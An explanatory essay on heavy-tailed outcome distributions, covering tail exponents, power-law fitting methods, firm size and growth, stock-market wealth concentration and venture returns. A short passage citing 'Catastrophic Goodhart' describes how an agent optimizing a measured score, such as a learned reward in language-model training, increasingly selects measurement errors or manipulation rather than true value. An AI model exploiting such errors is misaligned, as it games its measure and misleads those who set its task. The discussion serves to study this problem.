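# How heavy-tailed are the outcomes of real-world actions, and what this means for agents that optimize measured results

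## What a heavy tail is and how one is measured

An agent pursuing a goal, such as a person, firm or computer program, usually chooses its actions by some measured result, such as profit, citations or the estimated effect of a programme. In some lines of work, nearly every action contributes a modest amount, so the total result depends on how good the typical action is. In others, a few extreme results outweigh all the rest combined, and the agent could have skipped most of its actions without changing the total much. This difference depends on the tail of the outcome distribution, which describes how likely very large results are and how quickly that probability falls as the results get larger.

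Human height has a thin tail, since even the tallest adults are no more than about twice the average height. Town and city populations have a much heavier tail. According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the average city, town or village in the United States had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census. New York had about 8 million, nearly a thousand times as many, so the average is a poor description of where Americans live.

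### Heavy tails, light tails and the tail exponent

Tails are usually compared with that of the exponential distribution, where the probability of exceeding x falls by the same factor each time x increases by a fixed amount. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential. Formally, the product of e^(tx) and Pr(X > x) takes arbitrarily large values as x grows, for every positive t, however small. The tail of a light-tailed distribution falls at least as fast as that of some exponential, and the normal distribution's tail falls much faster. Nair and colleagues complain that researchers in different fields use "fat-tailed", "long-tailed", "scale-free" and "power-law" as synonyms for "heavy-tailed", or give the same word different meanings.

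The boundary matters because large totals tend to arise differently on either side of it. If two strangers have a combined height of 13 feet, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. With the heavy-tailed distributions in common use, a very large total usually comes from one very large term.

Two heavy-tailed families are the most commonly used in practice. One is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. Multiplying many independent positive factors tends to produce a log-normal, much as adding many independent terms tends to produce a normal. The spread of a log-normal depends on σ, the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. Its mean and variance are finite for any σ.

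A power law, or Pareto tail, is a tail in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x to the power of minus μ. In the pure Pareto distribution, with a smallest value x_min,

Pr(X > x) = (x_min / x)^μ for x ≥ x_min.

μ is the tail exponent, and a smaller μ means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^μ, whatever the starting value of x. That factor is 8 when μ is 3 and about 2.5 when μ is 1.3. The mean is infinite if μ is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if μ is 2 or less.

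Many papers quote a different exponent, that of the probability density. The density is the slope of the exceedance curve, so it falls one power faster, and a density exponent α corresponds to μ = α − 1. Clauset and colleagues use α for the density exponent, but Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, use it for the exceedance exponent, so "α = 1.9" means an infinite mean in the first paper and a finite mean in the second. Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, report that in some of the literature a reader can hardly guess which curve the exponent describes.

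What μ implies for concentration follows from a short calculation. In a pure Pareto distribution with μ above 1, the cases larger than x make up a fraction p = (x_min/x)^μ of all cases, and together they hold a fraction (x_min/x)^(μ−1) of the total. Eliminating x gives

share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/μ).

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives this formula and fits μ = 1.3 to the populations of US cities. At that exponent, the top 1% of cases hold about 35% of the total, compared with about 5% at μ = 3. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) calculates that the familiar rule that 20% of cases account for 80% of the result holds when μ is about 1.16. The table compares the formula with the shares for an exponential and a log-normal distribution.

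| Distribution | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (light-tailed) | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, μ = 3 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Pareto, μ = 2 | 10% | 1% |
| Pareto, μ = 1.3 | 35% | 12% |
| Pareto, μ = 1.1 | 66% | 43% |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 37% | 4% |

The term "heavy-tailed" implies less than people tend to assume. A Pareto with μ = 3 is heavy-tailed, yet its top 1% hold a slightly smaller share of the total than the top 1% of an exponential, and its tail is visibly heavier only much further out. A log-normal with σ = 2 has all moments finite, yet its top 1% hold about as large a share as the top 1% of a Pareto with infinite variance. They differ more further up, where the top 0.01% hold 4% of the log-normal's total and 12% of that Pareto's.

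The formula also assumes that the Pareto shape holds down to the smallest case, which is seldom true of real data. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) cautions that quantities computed from such a law can fit the data much worse than the law itself appeared to. A directly measured share for the top 1% is better evidence of concentration than a share computed from a fitted μ.

### Averages that do not settle

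A distribution can have an infinite mean even though every finite sample from it has a finite average. The standard example is the St. Petersburg lottery, an old puzzle that Chen and Wang retell. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. The chance of this is 2^(−n), so each possible value of n adds one dollar to the expected payoff. Because n has no upper limit, the expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than 20 dollars for a ticket.

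Two people who each played the game a thousand times could get very different averages. The law of large numbers normally makes the average of a growing sample converge to a fixed value, but when the mean is infinite there is no such value. With μ below 1, the average tends to rise as data accumulate, because larger samples tend to include larger extremes. At μ = 0.7, a hundred times as many observations typically raise the average about sevenfold.

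If μ lies between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, so averages converge slowly. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, but about twenty times as much at μ = 1.3. With limited data, the sample average is usually below the true mean, because most samples miss the rare, large results that raise it. The textbook standard error is also unreliable, because it relies on the sample variance, which does not converge to a finite value.

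Even when the variance is finite, an average can be imprecise unless the sample is very large. The log-normal with σ = 2 has a standard deviation more than seven times its mean, so it takes over 5,000 observations to reduce the standard error of an average to 10% of the mean. An agent with a few hundred results can hardly tell from its averages alone whether it faces this distribution or one with an infinite variance.

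### Fitting a tail to data

Taking logarithms of the power-law formula gives a straight line with slope −μ: log Pr(X > x) = −μ log x + constant. Since Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the nineteenth century, researchers have used this to estimate μ by plotting their data on logarithmic axes, fitting a line by least squares and reading off the slope. Much of the older evidence for power laws consists of such plots.

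A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight on such a plot. A high R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, adds little evidence because data that don't follow a power law often have one too. The slope is also unreliable. When the same researchers drew 10,000 values from a power law with a true μ of 1.5 and fitted a line to the histogram, they got μ = 0.39 with a stated error of 0.05. That estimate implies an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite. A line fitted to the cumulative plot gave 1.487, which is much closer but still off by more than forty times its stated error. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, also found that line-fitting is biased and that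 maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, is far more robust.

The procedure of Clauset and colleagues has become a common reference point. It runs as follows.

1. Choose the lower cut-off x_min. For each candidate, fit a power law to the observations above it and measure the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and of the fit (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance). Keep the candidate with the smallest gap.
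2. Fit the exponent by maximum likelihood. With n observations x_i above the cut-off, μ̂ = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), and the standard error is about μ̂/√n.
3. Test the fit. Generate a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted model, refit each, and count how often the gap is larger than the one in the real data. If that happens in 10% of cases or fewer, reject the power law.
4. Compare rivals. Compute how probable the data are under the power law and under a log-normal, an exponential and other candidates, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The comparison may end undecided.

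The formula in step 2 is the Hill estimator, which statisticians of extremes have used since 1975. For a Pareto variable, the logarithm of x/x_min follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/μ, so the reciprocal of the average logarithm gives an estimate of μ. With a cut-off of 100 and five results above it (120, 150, 200, 400 and 1,500), the logarithms of the ratios add up to 5.38, so μ̂ = 5/5.38, or 0.93. The standard error is 0.42, so the true mean could easily be finite or infinite. Counts that take only small whole values need a discrete version of the formula. In another of the simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the continuous version gave an estimate of 3.46 when the true μ was 1.5.

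Even a hundred observations in the tail leave a wide margin of error. With that many, an estimate of μ = 1.3 has a standard error of 0.13, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.05 to 1.55. By the top-share formula, the top 1% would hold about four-fifths of the total at the low end of that interval and about a fifth at the high end.

Tail observations are scarce because the cut-off discards nearly all the data. The procedure kept 580 of 19,447 American cities and towns. Of the 51 million customers who received calls on AT&T's long-distance network in one day, it kept about 103,000, with an uncertainty of 210,000, about twice the estimate itself. Clauset and colleagues estimate that a reliable cut-off needs about a thousand tail observations in their rather demanding test case. If 3% of cases lie in the tail, that requires more than 30,000 recorded outcomes, and few agents have recorded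 that many from their own actions.

When they ran the procedure on 24 data sets that others had proposed as power laws, 17 passed the test in step 3. When they compared the power law with rival distributions, it was fully convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. They could reject the exponential in all but three cases, but could reject the log-normal in only one. So the data can usually establish that a tail is heavy, but usually not that it is a power law.

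The log-normal is hard to exclude because it looks like a power law over any limited range. On a log-log plot it bends downward only gradually. For σ = 2, the local slope matches a power law with μ of about 1.3 at the one-in-a-hundred result and about 2.0 at the one-in-ten-thousand result. A researcher who fits a power law to such data will get an exponent that depends on the cut-off.

Much of the dispute among specialists is about where to set that cut-off. If it is too low, ordinary cases distort the exponent, and if it is too high, too few cases remain. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways to choose it and remark that analysts often then ignore the uncertainty in their choice. The traditional aid is the Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every possible number of retained observations. If the plot has a flat stretch,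 analysts read μ there. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Chen and Wang show a plot that levels off at about 0.85 once roughly the top 5% of fires are kept. For some data, no flat stretch appears. The Hill estimator also assumes a heavy tail and returns a positive exponent for any data, so a plot that never levels off may be the only sign that the tail is light.

The automatic rule in step 1 also has problems. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, cite evidence that the method can reject simulated data that do follow a power law. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) shows that when the rule chooses the cut-off, the estimated exponent does not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, so the usual error bars are unreliable. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold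 Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, ran a version of the rule on 3,440 lists of how many links each node in a network has. Many nodes have the same number of links, and the rule may keep only some of those at the cut-off. In about 10% of the fits, the choice of how many to keep moved the estimate across μ = 2, which changed whether the variance was judged finite.

Tail estimates are still useful, but the second digit of a published exponent deserves little weight unless it comes with a cut-off, a count of tail observations and a comparison with the log-normal. Conclusions about whether μ is above or below 1 or 2 deserve the least weight when the estimate is close to those values. Nair and colleagues advise against relying on any single method, which seems right.

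### Upper limits and the range an agent can reach

Every real outcome has an upper limit. A firm cannot earn more money than exists, and a health programme cannot save more people than are alive. So, strictly speaking, no real outcome has a heavy tail, let alone an infinite mean. Chen and Wang still defend infinite-mean models, arguing that they often fit better over the range of the data. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure a real data set came from such a model, and mentions the usual remedies of cutting the distribution off at some level or replacing the far tail with a lighter one.

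The cut makes the mean finite and also determines its value. If the bank behind the St. Petersburg lottery can pay at most 2^30 dollars, a little over a billion, the expected payoff of a ticket drops from infinity to 31 dollars. With a thousand times the funds, the expected payoff is 41 dollars. The limit has little effect here because μ is exactly 1. At μ = 0.7, each tenfold increase in the limit roughly doubles the mean, so an analyst cannot calculate the mean without knowing the limit.

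It is more useful to ask what shape the distribution has over the range an agent can reach. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper on training language models, treats a bounded quantity as "effectively heavy-tailed" if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to its limit. The range depends on how many outcomes the agent samples. An agent that takes a hundred actions will seldom meet a one-in-ten-thousand result, so for its purposes the log-normal with σ = 2 and the Pareto with μ = 1.3 are nearly the same. An agent that screens a million options will meet about a hundred such results, and the value of the best one will depend heavily on which of the two distributions it faces.

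### What the tail belongs to

A heavy tail in a data set may come from years of accumulation, from luck after an agent chooses an action, or from the way someone measured the result, rather than from the available actions themselves.

Many well-known heavy tails describe amounts that have built up over years, such as the size of a firm or a personal fortune. Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture*, a blog essay on start-up investing, gives a simple model of how this happens. Each company's value grows at the same continuous rate g, and the time until its owners sell follows an exponential distribution with mean i. The sale price exceeds x times the starting value only if the owners wait longer than ln(x)/g, which has probability x^(−1/(g·i)). This is a power law with μ = 1/(g·i). At a growth rate of 26% and an average wait of four years, μ is 0.96 and the mean sale price is infinite. The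 model produces this heavy tail even though every company grows steadily and none has an extreme year.

Random growth has a similar effect. Suppose a quantity is multiplied each year by an independent log-normal factor with σ = 0.4. In a single year, the largest 1% of factors make up less than 3% of the sum of all factors. After 25 years, σ has grown to 2, and the top 1% of the accumulated amounts hold 37% of the total. The final amounts alone can't show whether the largest came from a few exceptional actions or a long run of ordinary good years. Measuring how heavy the tail of single actions is therefore requires results recorded for each action.

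An action's foreseen value is what could be expected of it at the time of the choice, and its realised value is what it turned out to yield. Tickets in the St. Petersburg lottery have very unequal realised values but identical foreseen ones, so skill can't help in choosing between them, and the only way to improve the odds of a big prize is to hold more tickets. At the other extreme, an expert might know in advance which projects will be worth a thousand times as much as the others, and could ignore the rest. A table of past results looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of what people expected beforehand, such as forecasts, bids or scores given at the time of selection.

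The last distinction is between the true value V, which the agent or whoever set its task wants more of, and the measured outcome U, the number the agent uses to choose its actions. Kwa and colleagues write U = V + X, where X is the error. In their setting, X represents the faults of a reward learned from human judgements. More broadly, it can include random noise, effects that the measure omits, and manipulation of the measure.

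Data on outcomes are nearly always data on U. If V and X are independent and both have power-law tails, the tail of U has the smaller of their two exponents, and even a perfect fit to U cannot show which of them supplied it. This matters more as the agent optimizes harder, for instance by taking the best-scoring of a thousand options instead of the best of ten, because its pick then comes from further out in the tail of U and may be either an unusually good action or an unusually large error.

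## Firms: size, yearly growth and shareholder wealth

Firms keep more detailed records of their results than most other agents, and researchers have used those records to measure three easily confused quantities. A firm's size, in employees or sales, has built up over its whole life. Its yearly growth is the change in that size from one year to the next. Its shareholder wealth creation is what its owners gained by holding its shares instead of a safer investment, often over decades. All three have heavy tails. Only yearly growth comes close to measuring the results of recent actions, and it also includes the effects of everything else that happened to the firm that year.

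### Firm size

Economists traditionally described firm sizes with a log-normal distribution and used a power law only for the largest firms. Much of their data came from publicly traded companies, which are unusually large. In 1997, those in the US had an average of 4,605 employees. In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) used Census counts that included small businesses. He sorted the firms into size classes, each three times as wide as the one before, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the counts. In the preprint, the slope gave μ = 1.01 for employees, with a standard error of 0.04, and μ = 1.04 for revenue, both close to the μ = 1 that defines Zipf's law.

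If μ is 1, each size class in Axtell's counts should hold a third as many firms as the class below it. The ratio stays between 0.27 and 0.37 for firms with 14 to about 266,000 employees. The fit is poor for the smallest firms, with 1.6 million in the class of 2 to 4 employees and 1.3 million in the class of 5 to 13.

Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, used the confidential Census records of nearly five million firms. They first repeated Axtell's line-fitting and got μ = 1.057, close to his published 1.059, so any difference in their later estimates had to come from the method. Axtell had fitted his line to thirteen points, one for each size class, so the class with six giant firms counted as much as the class with a million one-employee firms. When they instead applied maximum likelihood to all firms, the best-fitting Pareto had μ =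 0.61, which implies an infinite mean, and a log-normal fitted better. They then repeated the comparison on the 1997 data with higher and higher cut-offs.

| Smallest size kept (employees) | Firms left | μ of the best Pareto | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,750,000 | 0.76 | Log-normal |
| 10 | 1,160,000 | 1.05 | Log-normal |
| 50 | 210,000 | 1.12 | Pareto |
| 200 | 43,000 | 1.05 | Pareto |
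| 1,000 | 8,100 | 1.01 | Log-normal |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1.23 | Log-normal |

The log-normal's advantage in the upper tail is smaller than it looks in the last column. The log-normal that best fits firms above 100 employees is so wide (σ = 4.85) that its local slope rises only from about 1.05 at 100 employees to 1.24 at 10,000. Over that range it is nearly a power law.

Neither a log-normal nor a Pareto distribution reproduces the largest firms' share of employment. In 1997, the roughly 800 firms with at least 10,000 employees had 24.7% of all employment. In simulations, the log-normal fitted to all firms gave them 0.2%, the Pareto with μ = 0.61 gave them 99.9%, and Axtell's Pareto gave them 36.6%. Kondo and colleagues got closer with a "convolution", in which a firm's size is the product of a log-normal factor and a Pareto factor. It put 15.6% of employment in the largest firms and matched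 the other size classes well. A mixture, in which each firm's size comes from one distribution or the other, had the highest likelihood but put 93% of employment in the largest firms.

The published version of *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2023) recommends the log-normal or, better, the convolution. The convolution is still a power law at the far end, because multiplying a Pareto variable by a log-normal factor does not change its tail exponent, μ. For firms in 1997, μ was 1.25. The dispute is therefore mainly about how close μ is to 1, rather than whether firm sizes are heavy-tailed.

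Whether the troubles of individual firms average out across an economy depends on the answer. Xavier Gabaix argued in 2011 that they do not, because a few firms are so large that their ups and downs move the national totals. Kondo and colleagues calculated how fast fluctuations in total employment shrink as the number of firms grows, assuming each firm has independent shocks of the same relative size. By their formulas, a hundred times as many firms would reduce the fluctuations tenfold if firm sizes are log-normal, about 2.5-fold at μ = 1.25 and only 1.3-fold at μ = 1.06. Below μ = 1 there would be no reduction. The same arithmetic applies to an investor who owns every firm in proportion to its size, so at μ = 1.06 thousands of holdings offer little more protection than a few dozen.

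### Growth in a single year

Researchers usually measure a firm's growth as the natural logarithm of this year's sales divided by last year's. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (Stanley, Amaral and colleagues, 1996) plotted the distribution of these growth rates for listed US manufacturers with similar sales. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, it looked like a tent, with two straight sides that met in a sharp peak. This is the shape of a Laplace distribution, in which increases and decreases both become exponentially rarer as they get larger. If growth came from many small independent influences, the rates would follow a normal distribution, which looks like a parabola on the same graph. A longer companion paper, *Scaling behavior in economics* (Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, 1996), noted that the tails were somewhat fatter than those of a Laplace distribution.

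Large listed companies sell many kinds of product, so the tent shape of their growth rates might have come from pooling different kinds of business. Bottazzi and Secchi checked this in *Explaining the Distribution of Firms Growth Rates*, using data on 8,091 Italian manufacturers in 55 sectors from 1989 to 1996. They fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter that equals 1 for the Laplace distribution and 2 for the normal. The estimate was 0.965 for all sectors together, and only four sectors had estimates significantly outside the range 0.9 to 1.1.

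An exponential tail in log growth means a power law in growth itself. Suppose log growth g is centred on zero and has a Laplace distribution with scale b, so that the chance of exceeding y is ½e^(−y/b) for any positive y. Sales grow by more than a factor x exactly when g is larger than ln x. So for x above 1,

Pr(growth factor > x) = ½ e^(−ln(x)/b) = ½ x^(−1/b).

This is a power-law tail with μ = 1/b. The lower side of the tent does not create such a tail in money lost, because a firm can lose at most all its sales.

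The scale b is much larger for small firms than for large ones. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, studied 24,233 listed US firms over 1961–2020, with more than a million growth rates. They divided the firms into 25 groups by size and measured each firm's volatility, the typical spread of its log growth around its own average. Volatility averaged 1.218 in the smallest group and 0.219 in the largest. Converted to the Laplace scale, these figures give b of about 0.97 and 0.17, so μ is about 1.0 for the smallest firms and 5.7 for the largest. By the formula above, a typical firm in the smallest group has about a 5% chance of growing tenfold in a year, while a typical firm in the largest group has about a one-in-a-million chance. These values are rough because firms of the same size differ in volatility and the real tails are fatter than exponential.

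When Moran and colleagues pooled all the firms, they found that sales rose or fell by a factor of more than 150 about once in a thousand observations. Not all of these changes lasted. The data compare one quarter's sales with the same quarter a year earlier, so a firm that sold almost nothing in one quarter can appear to have grown enormously a year later. In *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes*, de Silva, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues (2025) found that extreme sales growth tends to reverse. An agent that picked the firms with the highest recent growth would therefore pick many whose growth was about to fall.

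Volatility also falls with size more slowly than it would if large firms consisted of many equal, independent units. In that case, volatility would fall with the square root of size, and a firm a hundred times larger would be a tenth as volatile. Moran and colleagues found that volatility falls with size to the power of 0.20, close to the estimates from the 1990s. At that rate, a firm a hundred times larger is 40% as volatile. The very largest firms are more volatile than this rule predicts.

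Models in which a few products or customers dominate each firm's sales can reproduce the slow fall in volatility, but Moran and colleagues found that the models' other implications conflict with the data in three ways. The models apply Gabaix's argument about economies to a single firm. If the sizes of the firm's sub-units follow a power law with μ between 1 and 2, a few of them may account for most of its sales, and having many others does little to steady the total. A μ of 1.25 would match the observed fall in volatility.

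- **Too few very volatile firms.** The models predict that some large firms depend on one or two units and so are far more volatile than others of their size. When each firm's volatility is divided by the average for its size, the tail should have an exponent of about 1.25. The estimate was 4.6, which is a much thinner tail.
- **The wrong rate of decline.** The averages of squared, cubed and fourth-power volatility should all fall with size at the same rate. In the data they fell with size to the powers of 0.39, 0.51 and 0.58.
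- **Fat tails that remain.** Once each growth rate is divided by the firm's own volatility, the results should look normal, above all for large firms. They stayed fat-tailed at every size, and the part of the distribution that looked normal shrank from about 95% for the smallest firms to 84% for the largest.

Moran and colleagues favour the remaining possibility, that shocks hit many units of a large firm at once, for example through shared suppliers or damage to its reputation. They have early evidence that larger firms' growth moves more closely with the whole economy's growth. If they are right, the fat tail of firm growth is poor evidence about the results of individual products. Online experiments measure those results more directly.

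Bottazzi and Secchi show that the tent shape can arise even if firms do not differ in skill. In their model, identical firms compete for a limited number of business opportunities. The more opportunities a firm has already taken, the more likely it is to get the next one, so early luck helps a firm win later opportunities. As the numbers of firms and opportunities grow, the growth rates approach a Laplace distribution. The model does not prove that skill is unimportant.

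### From yearly growth to firm size

The simplest account of how yearly growth turns into unequal sizes comes from the French economist Robert Gibrat, who published it in 1931. He assumed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size, that growth in one year is unrelated to growth in the next, and that firms do not affect each other. If S is size and ε is the random growth rate in a year, then S at the end of the year is (1 + ε) times S at the start. After T years,

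ln S_T = ln S_0 + ln(1 + ε_1) + ln(1 + ε_2) + … + ln(1 + ε_T).

In this model, the logarithm of size is a sum of independent random terms. If their variance is finite, the central limit theorem implies that the sum approaches a normal distribution as the number of terms grows, so size approaches a log-normal distribution. The yearly terms need not be normal and can, for example, follow a Laplace distribution. Bottazzi and Secchi's data are consistent with this, because growth was closer to normal over longer periods. The shape parameter rose from 0.965 for one-year growth to 1.243 for seven-year growth. Moran and colleagues also found that the centre of the distribution became more normal over two to four years, but the extreme tails stayed fatter than they would if the years were independent.

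Suppose, for example, that every year each firm either grows by 25% or shrinks by 20%, with equal probability. One good year and one bad year cancel exactly, so the median firm is no larger after a century. Average firm size still grows by 2.5% a year, because a 25% gain adds more than a 20% loss removes from a firm of the same size. After a century, the average is nearly twelve times its original level.

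Under Gibrat's assumptions, the variance of log firm size grows in proportion to time. But Amaral and colleagues found that the size distribution of listed US manufacturers hardly changed between 1974 and 1993. Some other process must keep the distribution stable, and two of the usual candidates, random exit and a minimum size, also turn the log-normal into a power law.

With random exit, a fraction δ of firms closes each year, whatever their size, and new small firms take their place. Suppose that the number of firms larger than x is C·x^(−μ). A firm whose size is multiplied by R will be larger than x next year if it is larger than x/R now, and the number of firms above x/R is R^μ times the number above x. Averaging over R and removing the firms that close, the tail stays the same from year to year if

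(1 − δ) × average of R^μ = 1.

Zipf's law (μ = 1) holds when the average growth of surviving firms exactly makes up for closures. In the example above, that happens when 2.4% of firms close each year. If only 1% close, μ falls to 0.64 because more firms last long enough to become enormous. If 5% close, μ rises to 1.45. *Inequality Math*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, similarly argues that exponents near 1 are common because growth and closure roughly balance.

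*Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* (2026), a study of ancient Japanese burial mounds, compares them with the sales of Japanese firms in 2005. In competitive industries such as manufacturing and retail, μ is close to 1. The paper suggests that the tail can be heavier where firms seldom close, with μ approaching 0.5. This direction agrees with the formula, but the difference between industries could have other causes.

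A minimum firm size can produce a power-law tail even if no firms close. If firms tend to shrink relative to the average, as the median firm would in the growing economy just described, but cannot fall below the minimum, many gather near it and the few with a long run of good years form the tail. In a pure Pareto distribution, the average is μ/(μ − 1) times the minimum. An average of twenty times the minimum therefore implies a μ of about 1.05, and μ is close to 1 whenever the average is many times the minimum.

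These models explain the shape of the size distribution better than they explain the behaviour of firms. The survey *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* separates two versions of Gibrat's law, one for the mean of growth rates and one for their variance. Under the second, the variance of growth does not depend on firm size, which the work on volatility contradicts. In *Firm Sizes*, Axtell (2006) found that the fluctuations in a standard random-growth process were quite different from those of real firms, and he called such processes "fables of firm growth". Quite different kinds of yearly growth can lead to nearly the same size distribution.

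### Shareholder wealth

A firm's size matters less to its owners than the return on their investment. Bessembinder (2026), *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, calculates this return for every US common stock in the main academic database of share prices, covering 29,754 stocks from 29,081 firms between 1926 and 2025. The calculation assumes that an investor bought each stock when it was first listed, reinvested all dividends and held it until it left the market or the study period ended.

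The mean lifetime return was 30,621%, and the median was −6.9%. Just under half of stocks (48.2%) had a positive return. About 41% beat one-month Treasury bills, short-term US government debt that investors treat as almost risk-free, and 28% beat the stock market as a whole, according to a table that the newsletter Public Markets took from the paper. Morrow (2026) reports in *The last century was great for US stocks*, written for the W. P. Carey School of Business, where Bessembinder works, that the market as a whole still returned 10.1% a year when weighted by company value, against 3.3% for Treasuries.

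His second measure, shareholder wealth creation, is in dollars. It is how much richer or poorer a firm's shareholders ended up than if they had kept the same money in Treasury bills (LeCompte 2026, *Ever Increasing Concentration of Wealth Creation?*). Over the century the total came to about $91 trillion, and 46 firms accounted for half of it.

| Period | Firms | Net wealth created | Firms behind half of it |
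|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2016 | 25,383 | $42.6 trillion | 89 (0.35%) |
| 2017–2025 | 7,820 | $48.4 trillion | 13 (0.17%) |
| 1926–2025 | 29,081 | $91.0 trillion | 46 (0.16%) |

The first row covers the same years as Bessembinder's 2018 study, but the figures then were slightly different. According to *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, 86 stocks had made half of the total, or $16 trillion. The new paper measures wealth as of December 2025, which may explain part of the change in dollars. The main result, that most stocks returned less than Treasury bills, has hardly changed. The share was four in seven (about 57%) in the earlier data, according to the business school's *Depressed enough yet?* (2019), and is about 59% in the new data. Bessembinder's study of some 64,000 stocks worldwide from 1991 to 2020 found a similar pattern outside the United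 States, where 57.4% of stocks returned less than US Treasury bills.

Under 4% of firms created all of the net wealth, a figure that news reports often repeat, but it makes the concentration sound more extreme than it is. The 17,197 firms that did worse than Treasury bills lost a total of $10.7 trillion, and another 10,802 firms gained just enough to cancel that loss. The remaining 1,082 firms therefore made all of the net gain but about 90% of the gross gains. The 46 firms that created the most wealth made about 45% of the gross gains, which is close to their share of the net gain.

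### Compounding and single decisions

Compounding by itself produces gaps like the one between the mean of 30,621% and the negative median, as it did in the example of firms that gain 25% or lose 20% each year.

The stocks with the highest lifetime returns in Bessembinder's data were listed for a long time and had fairly ordinary annual returns. The top thirty earned a median of 13.0% a year and were listed for an average of 93.9 years, while half of all stocks were listed for 6.8 years or less, according to Morningstar. An investment earning 13.0% a year for 93.9 years would grow to nearly 100,000 times its original value. Even at the market's 10.1%, it would grow to about 8,400 times its original value, so the extra three percentage points a year make the final amount about twelve times as large. Altria, the tobacco company with the highest lifetime return, earned 16.5% a year over the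 full century, and the building-materials company Vulcan earned 14.0%. One dollar in Altria became $4.4 million, nearly nine times as much as a dollar in Vulcan.

Even the extra three points need not reflect better management. If a stock's return differs from the market's by 25 percentage points in a typical year, chance alone would typically move its average annual return over 94 years about 2.6 points above or below the market's. Because the thirty best stocks were picked afterwards, many of them were probably lucky. Managers' decisions surely helped these firms survive for 94 years, but survival that long requires luck and many adequate decisions rather than a single great one.

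Thirteen firms accounted for half of the $48 trillion in shareholder wealth created between 2017 and 2025, and the chip designer Nvidia alone accounted for 9.3%, or about $4.5 trillion. Nine years at the market's long-run return would multiply an investment by only 2.4, so long compounding can't explain this concentration. Starting size explains part of it, since a firm worth a hundred times as much as another creates a hundred times as many dollars at the same rate of return. Another part is that share prices depend on expected future profits, so a price can multiply within a few years because investors change their minds about decisions that managers made long before.

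Yearly sales growth gives a closer look at the effects of decisions, and it is heavy-tailed even without acquisitions, which can double a firm's sales overnight. Bottazzi and Secchi removed the effect of acquisitions by treating firms that merged at any time as one firm throughout, and the distribution of growth rates was still tent-shaped. The remaining internal growth combines a year of new products, lost customers, price changes and events outside the firm's control, so it doesn't show how heavy-tailed the outcomes of a single managerial decision are.

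Investors are in a different position, because buying a stock is a single action with a recorded result. Returns over a stock's lifetime are very heavy-tailed, but they don't show how much of the result anyone foresaw. Bessembinder, quoted in Morrow (2026), *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, distinguishes identifying the winners in hindsight from identifying them in advance. For an investor who can't identify them in advance, the main danger is missing them. A hundred firms drawn at random from his sample would include at least one of the 46 only about 15% of the time.

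## Venture investments

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Each investment has a date, a price and eventually a result, so it is much closer to a single action than a firm's yearly growth is. The investor can lose no more than the stake but can gain many times that amount. According to Othman (2020), *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, Peter Thiel made about $1.1 billion from a half-million-dollar investment in Facebook, or 2,200 times his stake. Thiel believes venture returns follow a power law and advises investors to hold only seven or eight companies that could each return ten times the money. Othman, a researcher at the start-up investing platform AngelList, agrees about the power law but recommends holding as many companies as possible.

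### The tail in AngelList's records

Othman analysed 1,808 early-stage investments on the platform. Each was at least a year old and had either changed in value or ended in a sale or stock-market listing. For the investments that made money, he estimated a density exponent α of about 2.3, so μ is about 1.3. At that value the mean return is finite and the variance is infinite.

Othman also fitted a log-normal distribution, which would result if company values changed by independent random percentages, as in Gibrat's model of firm growth. It followed the data closely up to returns of about ten times the stake, but above that it fell faster than the data did. The best investment returned more than a hundred times the stake, which Othman considers virtually impossible under the fitted log-normal, so he prefers the power law.

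This comparison is biased towards the power law. The log-normal is fitted to all profitable investments, so small gains largely determine its shape, whereas the software Othman used for the power law follows the procedure of Clauset and colleagues, which keeps only results above a cut-off. A fairer test would fit both curves to the same tail.

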